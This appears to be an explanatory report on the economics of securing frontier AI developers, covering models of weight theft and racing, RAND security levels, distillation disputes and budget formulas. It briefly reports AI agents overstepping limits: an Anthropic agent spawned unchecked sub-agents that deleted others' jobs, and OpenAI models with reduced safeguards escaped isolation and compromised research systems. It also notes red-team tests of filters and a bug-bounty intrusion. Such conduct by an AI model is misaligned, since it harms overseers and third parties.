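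Repairing a security flaw is a poor substitute for preventing the theft of model weights, because the thief keeps the copy and benefits from it until the model is obsolete. If the model takes a year to become obsolete and an ordinary repair takes a week, the deterrence condition requires the developer to find flaws 52 times as fast as it would if the repair ended the thief's benefit.

### Why a defender's early advantage can erode

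*The Adversarial Discount* focuses on how attackers adapt. In its model, an attacker's spending on AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's existing tools less effective, for example when the attacker learns to evade a detector. The second effect is worth more to the attacker when there are more defenses to evade.

The model's arms race ratio, R, measures which side gets more from its next unit of investment:

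R = (rise in breach chance from one more unit of attack) / (fall in breach chance from one more unit of defense)

Defense has the advantage when R is below 1. Suppose the attacker hasn't yet invested and the defender has d units. With simple values for the other parameters,

R = 0.5 × (1 + d) + 0.25 × d

At the start, a unit of defense does twice as much as a unit of attack. This advantage disappears once the defender has two thirds of a unit, and at two units R is 2, so attack does twice as much as defense. The first term accounts for most of the increase in R and comes from ordinary diminishing returns to defense. The second term is what the paper calls the erosion premium, the attacker's extra return from weakening existing defenses.

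Spending on defense can still be worthwhile when R is high. If the chance of a breach starts at 50%, two units of defense halve it to 25%. If the attacker then buys a unit that makes its attacks 41% stronger and the defenses 20% weaker, the chance rises to 35%, but without any defense it would have risen to 59%. R compares units of effort rather than dollars, so a defender with an R of 0.5 has no advantage per dollar if its units cost twice as much as the attacker's.

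If the model has a single equilibrium, both sides eventually reach it from any starting point. A defender that invests late therefore suffers more breaches in the meantime but reaches the same equilibrium. This conclusion is too optimistic for a developer whose weights could be stolen during the delay.

Most organizations also have several places to defend. If a company must divide a fixed capacity for analyzing warning signs among ten systems and never compares what it sees in them, an initial R of 0.5 becomes 5. R stays at 0.5 if the systems share all their information and rises to 0.9 if they share half. These figures assume that analysts' attention is the bottleneck, but they are a reason to connect existing monitoring before buying more. Better monitoring may not end attacks by a state that badly wants the target. *The Adversarial Discount* predicts that such an attacker will switch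 from complex campaigns to simpler ones that leave fewer traces.

### Racing or pausing

The security models take the target's value as given. Race models explain where some of that value comes from but leave out theft and sabotage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard, following Hirshleifer's difference form.

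The states' choices depend on how bad they think losing control would be, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely. The table uses the formulas in the paper's appendix for a winner-takes-all race in which the more capable side usually wins.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
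| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes preemption, subversion, trust and safe harmony. In trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to. In subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to be careful, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance. A smaller prize for the winner makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, two equal states can both pause once the harm from losing control reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6.

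To "pause" in these formulas means to finish the race without taking risks, which is less than a moratorium, because one of the two states always wins, even when both pause. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and government summits as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but none of these measures that harm against the value of winning, and the thresholds depend on that comparison.

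The model holds the capability gap fixed, but the table shows what could happen if theft narrowed it. Suppose the harm from losing control is 4. A leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses, and so does the laggard. If the laggard steals enough to draw level, a race becomes possible again, because each state now has to trust the other. In this model, security against theft therefore also helps preserve the leader's ability to slow down.

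### How fast to go

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace in between. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

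Suppose that progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up 20. Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs for the annual risk of disaster are the same 10% and 20%:

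- **Below 10%**, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with safety research cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- **Between 10% and 20%**, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
- **Above 20%**, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because keeping pace with it then requires less slowing down. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2% and 4%.

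Under pacing, the leader does most of the slowing down. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then it stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, unless safety research is so far behind that the leader prefers to race forever. When the risk of disaster is between the two cutoffs, waiting makes sense only if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of this case, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

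Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can race for a while before its rival notices. With profits discounted at 30% a year, the formulas imply that pacing can continue in the example above only if the delay in detection is no longer than about 6 months when the annual risk of disaster is 11%, 13 months at 12%, and just over 3 years at 15%. At 20% or more, pacing can continue however long the delay.

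Security spending that keeps rivals away from a developer's models can also keep them from knowing how far the developer has progressed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, access to a developer's internal work. An evaluator could confirm how capable a model is without releasing its weights.

### What each model leaves out

None of the models above makes production, defense and attack all matters of choice:

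| Model | Production | Defense | Attack | Fixed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Loeb | Absent | Choice | Fixed probability | Loss from a breach |
| Ebel and Mitra | Absent | Choice | Choice | Loss and attacker's gain |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Absent | Choice of finding and repair | Choice | Loss and attacker's gain |
| *The Adversarial Discount* | Absent | Choice | Choice | Loss and attacker's gain |
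| Roussel and colleagues | Choice to race or pause | Absent | Absent | Gap between the states |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Choice of speed | Absent | Absent | Pace of safety research |

Chowdhury and Topolyan's model of theft includes production, defense and attack, but it covers a single period and has no race, and a successful thief takes everything the defender has produced.

A security model without production can show how much protection a given system deserves, but not whether an engineer would do more good in research. It also leaves out Kolmar's finding that each gain in output calls for more defense. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a new AI system twice as valuable to attackers would double the deterrence threshold. A developer buying both kinds of defense could meet it by finding and repairing flaws at rates 41% higher. Its spending would rise by more than 41%, because the defender pays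 only for improvements on its starting rates. With the costs in the deterrence row of the table of regimes, spending would rise by 94%. If the developer could not speed up repair, as with stolen weights, it would have to double its rate of finding flaws.

The race models have the opposite gap, because they leave out theft. A leader keeps every advantage until its rival catches up by its own efforts, which makes speed look more valuable than it is for a developer with weak security. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, if a laggard one year behind at full speed stole the leader's technology, the leader's profits would fall by 18% and the laggard's would rise by 49%.

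The two race models also differ on whether such a theft would make the race more dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model it could, because the danger comes from whichever side wins, and closing the gap can make both sides race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from the most advanced system, so a laggard that catches up adds no immediate risk, and a leader following the pacing strategy might have waited for the laggard anyway. The safety case for protecting a lead is therefore strongest if a laggard would be reckless with what it stole, and weaker if both developers would slow down once they were level.

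## Recorded attacks on AI developers and the state of their defenses

The formal models assume that the attacker's chance of success and the price of defense are known. Public records show fairly well who attacks AI developers and how strong the developers' defenses are, but contain only scattered information about what those defenses cost.

### Leaks and break-ins

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing an AI model's weights as of December 2025. A year later, news reports about developers' security still described such a theft only as a risk.

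*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, found, however, that the weights of a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. It cites news reports about a model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders, and in each case someone passed a copy on. Nobody had to break in, so these leaks are poor evidence of how well either company could have resisted an intruder.

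Other incidents gave outsiders information or access. In 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw and were using its models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access to that model for about two weeks but took no weights or customer data.

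Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Majumdar and Chavan's model uses a single repair rate for the whole period from a break-in to its end, but here almost all of that time passed before the company knew. Taking a full day to respond would have lengthened the two weeks by only 7%. Spending on detection would have helped far more than spending on a faster response.

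In September 2026, security researchers broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a rival's model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies them as three people from Hacktron, a small firm in India. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, so it belongs under defense rather than attack. It still shows that a small team with a good AI model can get inside a leading developer, though not how often such attempts fail.

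The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weaker evidence of security than it seems. According to RAND, most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose an observer in 2024 thought there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a leading developer's weights, and that any such theft had a 20% chance of becoming public each year. Two years without a public report of theft would lower the estimate only to 22%.

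### Distillation campaigns

Distillation leaves more traces than a break-in, because the developer can see the requests that the other party sends its model. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused China-based AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies said the campaigns had run since late 2024, and listed the models each company had targeted.

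The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to the summary of their notice in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026). They object that these companies used it aggressively to extract restricted capabilities, and that the campaigns form the core of the companies' development strategy.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from one another's models in this way. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments were about to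 hold talks (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), which gave both a reason to take a firm position.

The dispute is partly about whether this kind of copying is wrong, which more data would not settle, and partly about how much the companies gained from it. Anthropic, which competes with them, separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven China-based labs. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. A company could send millions of requests and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

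There is better evidence that distillation can work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's commentary on the company's report, describes how Anthropic tested its defenses by training other models on real conversations with Claude. When Anthropic shortened and paraphrased Claude's displayed reasoning before the training, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking. Results for biology were mixed. At the time, the new defenses covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as not yet highly robust against a determined attacker.

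Distillation gives an attacker only some of a model's abilities, and the attacker needs a model of its own to train. An attacker who steals the weights gets the whole model and can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. A distiller may even be a paying customer. In terms of the conflict models, distillation is appropriation with a small contestable share and a low cost of attack.

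Anthropic warns that blocking distillation could encourage theft of model weights. Each restriction on legitimate access makes distillation more expensive, so theft becomes comparatively more attractive.

For example, suppose a developer's lead is worth 100 to a laggard, and the developer loses whatever the laggard gains. Distillation costs 5 and captures 30. Theft costs 30 and has a 40% chance of capturing all 100. The laggard nets 25 on average from distillation alone, 10 from theft alone and 23 from doing both, so it only distills.

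Now suppose the developer halves what distillation yields. Distillation alone then nets 10, theft alone still nets 10, and doing both nets 14. The laggard does both, and the developer's expected loss rises from 30 to 49. If the developer also makes theft cost more than 34, the laggard goes back to distilling alone and the loss falls to 15. A developer that blocks distillation without securing its weights could therefore end up worse off. The numbers are invented, and real distillers may lack the skills to steal weights, in which case the warning doesn't apply.

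### The five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, each of the five levels corresponds to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
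| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 routes an attacker could take to a model's weights, from outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They generally assigned each defense to the lowest level at which some attacker could use the route it blocks. Eight of the routes are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states.

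The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, so the evidence for the upper levels is weaker than for the lower ones. Each feasibility score refers to a single operation. If ten independent operations each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

At level 3, a developer keeps its weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, gives few people access to them, and lets everyone else use the model only through interfaces that make copying hard. It also has a program for detecting disloyal insiders. The upper levels require changes to the hardware and the buildings, including physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, specialized hardware that can run a model without revealing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible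 and would likely require help from national security agencies.

States are more dangerous than the budgets in the table suggest. A criminal group may have to buy or develop its tools for one operation, but an intelligence agency has usually paid for them already and can use them many times. Deterrence depends on the additional cost of attacking one more target, which for a state is much less than the total cost of building the capability. The unit cost of attack, a in Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, is therefore low for the attackers that the upper levels are meant to stop.

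According to figures RAND collected, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, or 10% to 20% of its military budget, which fits the prediction that a poor contestant will specialize in attack. A level 5 operation at the $1 billion limit would take more than a quarter of that annual US cyber operations budget, so even the richest states can afford very few of them. Whether a developer needs level 5 security therefore depends on whether a state would count its weights among those few targets.

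In 2024, leading AI models were already valuable compared with the cost of an attack. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while the budget for a level 4 operation is at most $10 million. Training cost is an imperfect measure of a model's value to a thief, which depends on what else the thief could use and how soon the model will be obsolete.

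The scale leaves out two important kinds of loss, the first of which is sabotage. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a developer could reach level 5 and still be vulnerable to attacks that corrupt a training run or shut down a data center.

The other is the loss of ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study, points out that someone can convey a research insight in a short conversation or by showing a screen. It identifies 44 ways such knowledge could escape and proposes five separate levels for protecting it. In December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A spy could benefit from a good description of such a discovery without having the model's weights.

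### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

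Level 3 is the level that should stop criminals and insiders, so a company just below it may be vulnerable to them as well as to states. Accounts differ on whether both companies fall short of it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026), like Faisal, puts them at or just below it.

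Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable criticism of the precise rating, because outsiders can't credit defenses that a company keeps secret, and Anthropic keeps many of its defenses secret for good reason. But outsiders also can't see internal mistakes, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating.

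Other outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, thought most were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4. The speaker stressed that companies don't publish this information. The agreement between these estimates adds less confidence than it would if each had come from a separate inspection.

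The objection matters less for the broader conclusion that neither company could stop a determined state, because Anthropic says the same about itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's ASL-3 protections, which are part of its own safety policy and not a RAND level. They aim to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers.

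RAND's level 3 and ASL-3 are different standards, despite their similar numbers. RAND's level covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. That difference alone could explain a rating just below level 3, although the accounts of the reviews don't include the reviewers' reasons.

In May 2025, shortly before first applying the ASL-3 standard to a model that month, Anthropic narrowed the threats the standard covered. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the company changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's influence, according to its Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026). This was a substantial exclusion, since experts interviewed for RAND's study generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. However, outsiders can judge a company's security better when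 it states what it cannot stop than when it promises strong security in general terms.

The August report gives three reasons why protecting weights will get harder:

- Developers keep adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies.
- AI is making attackers more capable faster than defenses are improving.
- The incentive to steal weights grows as developers restrict other ways of getting at a model's abilities.

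Events in 2026 support the second reason. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If so, the classes in RAND's table are shifting. A group with the budget of a criminal syndicate may gain abilities that only states had in 2024, and a developer whose defenses stayed the same would then fall to a lower level. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, starting from equal unit costs, halving the cost of attack raises the share of the budget needed for deterrence from 50% to 67%. AI also helps defenders, which would offset some of the attackers' gains.

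An incident at Anthropic shows how hard sabotage could be to detect. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents' actions, and found out only because of the damage. It believes the agent deleted the jobs by mistake while trying to delete its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the problem. A saboteur who quietly corrupted data, instead of deleting jobs that people would miss, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

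Under Anthropic's plans, stronger defenses may arrive late. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. A model that could do so would be far more valuable to steal than today's models, and Anthropic might have it for several months before the improvements were in place. The company expects to have finished most of the roadmap's other goals by early 2027.

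### What strict security costs

AI developers disclose little about how much money and staff they devote to security. When Anthropic set out its ASL-3 security standard, it expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5% to 10% of its employees, including people who work only partly on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the leading companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks. Faisal's account of her criticism includes no dollar figure for either company.

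The staffing figure of 5% to 10% is close to one result from the conflict models. At equal unit costs, a defender that tolerates some attack spends about 6% of its budget on defense when a fifth of its output is contestable. The comparison is loose because a developer also spends heavily on computing. If security takes a smaller share of the computing budget than of the staff, its share of total spending is lower than the staffing figure. The match also doesn't show that 5% to 10% is the right amount, since nobody has measured the contestable share or the unit costs.

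For a company in a race, the speed lost to security may matter more than the money spent on it, and some defenses slow research far more than others. Some of the strongest protections for weights barely affect research, because weights are very large files and few people need to read them directly. According to RAND, a leading model in 2024 took up terabytes. If a company limited the data leaving a secure system to one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes would take 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. That connection could still carry more than 100,000 words of text a second, so the limit would barely affect people who only needed the model's answers.

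Limits on outgoing data are one of the ten controls that Anthropic lists in its August report. Others include a second person's approval for access to weights, a list of approved software, and hourly identity checks for people with special privileges on its cloud systems. If each check took 30 seconds, the checks would use about 0.8% of those people's working time. The company attached caveats to six of the ten controls but withheld the details from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

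A limit on outgoing data protects research ideas much less than it protects model weights, because a one-page description of an idea would pass through the same connection in a fraction of a second. Ideas are therefore easier to steal, and protecting them disrupts research more. A company has to restrict which employees may talk to one another and what they may read, which slows the exchanges that produce new ideas.

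Isolated networks are likely to slow research more than any other security measure. Researchers on one can't freely use outside software, online services or their usual tools, and every update has to pass through a controlled checkpoint. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on such environments from May 15 to September 30 so the people involved could focus on more ordinary security improvements. It said it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

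By October, the company had built prototypes that imitate its main research processes under extreme security. It spent most of the effort on running real workloads in them to measure how much the prototypes reduce productivity, and did little on physical security. It plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon, which should be easier than isolating research because a finished model needs less interaction with the outside world.

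The roadmap does not give the result of those productivity tests. If isolation made research 10% slower, a year's work would take 13.3 months. At 30% it would take 17.1 months, enough for a developer to lose a lead of a few months in the first year. Anthropic's decision to postpone the project is some evidence that it considers the slowdown large, but the reason it gave was that ordinary improvements would do more for safety in the near term. That is plausible for a developer that hasn't fully reached level 3, because isolating a network does little good if an insider can still steal the weights.

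The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into concrete requirements, takes productivity into account. It argues that AI developers need standards made for their own work, which they can update as that work changes. Rules written for classified government networks would probably slow a research company down more than necessary.

Security measures can also reduce revenue. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because it can identify some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Customers who chose the company because it stored none of their data may object, and the commentary on the August report suggests that some in heavily regulated industries could leave. Shortening the reasoning that a model displays, to defend against distillation, also means that honest customers see less of it.

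Better AI may lower some of these costs. By October 2026, Anthropic had built an automated system that looks for weaknesses in the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The company compared it with outside experts who had competed for rewards on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the human competitions had taken weeks to months. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, such a large drop in the cost of finding flaws can make deterrence worthwhile where it wasn't before. However, filters are easier to test automatically than a whole company's networks and staff, and attackers could build similar systems.

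A developer might not have to pay for the highest security level alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it, and warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources as well as states. One economic argument for sharing the cost is that a stolen model would harm many people besides the company that lost it. However, public money would not stop an isolated network from slowing researchers down.

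## How a leader should divide its budget

A simple formula combining the ratio form with the contestable share illustrates how a leading AI developer might divide its budget between security and capability. Nobody has measured the formula's inputs, so it is not a forecast.

Let s be the share of its budget that the leader spends on security. Let t be the share of its lead that no attack can take, so the contestable share is 1 − t. Let a be the attacker's effort as a fraction of the leader's budget (in earlier sections, a stood for the attacker's unit cost). With m = 1, the leader chooses s to maximize

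(1 − s) × [t + (1 − t) × s/(s + a)]

The first factor is what the leader produces, and the brackets contain the share of it that the leader expects to keep. The best choice is

s = √((1 − t) × a × (1 + a)) − a

or zero if this is negative.

If everything is contestable and the attacker's effort equals 10% of the leader's budget, the leader should spend 23% of its budget on security. It then produces 77% of what it could have produced with no security spending, and keeps that output 70% of the time, so on average it keeps 54% of what it could have produced. The table gives the best security share for other cases.

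| Attacker's effort (a) | Nothing safe (t = 0) | Half safe (t = 0.5) | Four fifths safe (t = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros appear because spending the first 1% of the budget on security protects about (1 − t)/a percent of the lead but reduces production by t percent. Once t exceeds 1/(1 + a), even that first 1% loses more than it protects, and the leader does better to give up the contestable part and keep building.

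The best share for security never exceeds (1 − √t)/2, whatever the attacker's effort. That is half the budget if nothing is safe, 15% if half the lead is safe, and 5% if four fifths is. A developer that knows roughly how much an intruder could take can therefore set a ceiling on its security budget without knowing how hard anyone is trying to break in. Small errors in the share matter little. With t at 0.5 and a at 0.1, any share between 8% and 20% gives a result within 3% of the best one.

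RAND's classes of attacker suggest a range for a. For a developer with a budget of $20 billion, a is 0.0005 against a level 4 operation costing $10 million and 0.05 against a level 5 operation costing $1 billion. If half the lead is safe, the best share of the budget to spend on security is 1.5% against the first and 11% against the second. As the attacker gets stronger, defense becomes more valuable at first and then close to futile. A state that already owns its hacking tools, for example, gets more from each dollar. If its dollars were ten times as effective, the best share against the level 5 operation would still be 11%, but the chance of keeping the contestable part of the lead would fall from 69% to 18%.

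### How much of an AI lead can a thief take?

The safe share, t, is high if the leader's advantage comes mostly from its data centers, engineers and customers, and low if it comes from a single model or a few research ideas.

A leader can also spend money to raise t. In the example where a is 0.1, raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth about 5% of everything the leader produces. Governments can also raise t. IFP, an American think tank, recommends closing gaps in US controls on chip exports, which would leave a foreign thief with fewer chips to run a stolen model on.

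Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points to the cost of inference (running a trained model) as another influence on t. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. If progress comes mainly from this, a thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but must still pay the full cost of running the model.

Ord gives rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class: a trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training data, and 1,000 tokens per answer. On these figures, answering takes more computing than training did after 10 billion answers. A thief who wanted 100 billion answers would therefore save only 9% of the total computing by stealing the model instead of training it. If each answer took 100 times as many tokens, the saving would shrink to 0.1%.

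The argument is strongest for a thief who wants to compete with the leader commercially. A thief who wanted only a million of those longer answers, perhaps to find software flaws or design a weapon, would save 99% of the computing by stealing the model. A laggard that could not have trained such a model at any price gains more than this saving suggests. Costly inference therefore protects a developer's market better than it protects the public from misuse.

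Ord finds the effects less clear when developers use the extra inference during training. He describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The program searched many moves ahead to improve on its neural network's first guesses, and DeepMind then trained the network to make the better moves without searching. After 40 days, the network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. A thief who copied the network could have played at the 3,055 level without paying for the training, and would have had to pay only for the search. Ord expects developers to use inference in both ways, so t could rise or fall.

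Part of a lead may also disappear without any theft. An article in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than the weapons of past arms races, so a temporary lead will bring little reward. In the example, if rivals would soon rediscover half of the contestable part anyway, the safe part makes up two thirds of what remains, and the best share of the budget to spend on security falls from 13% to 9%.

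### An attacker that responds

The formula treats the attacker's effort as fixed. Suppose instead that the attacker chooses its effort to maximize its gain, that this gain equals the leader's loss, and that both sides have equal unit costs. If half the lead is safe from theft and both sides choose at the same time, the leader spends 14% of its budget on security, the attacker's effort equals 11% of the leader's budget, close to the 10% assumed above, and theft succeeds 44% of the time.

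If the leader can commit to its defense first and the attacker can see it, the best share of the leader's budget to spend on defense rises to 21% and the chance of theft falls to 27%. Full deterrence would take 33%. The leader's expected result is 67% or 68% of its potential in all three cases, so its own payoff gives it little reason to prefer the safer ones.

A state might value the leader's technology far more than the leader does, for military reasons. If the state values the contestable part at five times what the leader would lose, and both choose at once, the state's effort rises to 40% of the leader's budget. The best share for the leader to spend on security barely changes, at 13%, and theft now succeeds 76% of the time. A company that considers only its own profits may therefore rationally choose a weak defense against a determined state.

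### Research time

Security takes up more resources than its budget shows if it slows everyone else down. Suppose each 1% of the budget spent on security also delays research enough to lose another 1% of output. With t at 0.5 and a at 0.1, the best share for security falls from 13% to 7%.

In a race, it can be easier to measure losses in months. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and would lose half of that lead if someone stole its weights. Security that slows research by 10% sets the leader back 1.2 months over a year, so it is worth the delay only if it lowers that year's chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. With a one-year lead, 20 points would be enough. With a two-month lead, theft would set the leader back only one month, so no reduction in risk could justify the delay.

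By this calculation, a developer that is only just ahead has the weakest commercial reason to accept security measures that slow its research, however dangerous its model would be in the wrong hands. The calculation does not apply to measures that hardly slow research, such as limits on outgoing data.

### Harm that the developer does not bear

When the harm that theft does to other people is k times the developer's own loss, the best share for society is

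s = √((1 + k) × (1 − t) × a × (1 + a)) − a

With t at 0.5 and a at 0.1, the developer would choose to spend 13% of its budget on security. Society would want it to spend 23% if the harm to others equaled the developer's loss, and 37% if the harm were three times as large. If the harm were more than 21 times as large, no security budget would be enough, and it would be better not to build the model under that level of attack.

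How much extra security a government should want depends on who the thief is and whose losses the government counts. If one domestic company steals from another, much of the developer's loss is a gain to its rival, and k could even be negative. If a hostile state steals the model, that state's gain may be part of the harm.

Poor security can also hurt outsiders even when nobody steals anything. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests in which OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

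OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. A company can have reason to request its own regulation, because a developer that alone adopts security measures that slow its work loses ground to its competitors, while a rule that slows them all equally does not change who is ahead. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, who criticized the leading companies' security spending, also thinks governments should require them to do more. However, a domestic rule does not slow foreign rivals, so the objection about lost time still applies to a race between countries.

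Governments could instead pay part of the cost. IFP wants US defense and intelligence agencies, among others, to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A prototype would show how much strict security costs in practice. Companies have little reason to pay to find this out themselves.

### Securing developers against states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies needed much stronger security because they were building a technology that would decide the balance of power. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) draws partly on his account for one of its scenarios, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development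 worldwide. The purpose of such a project is to have something that no rival has, so its t is very low and it would need a large security budget.

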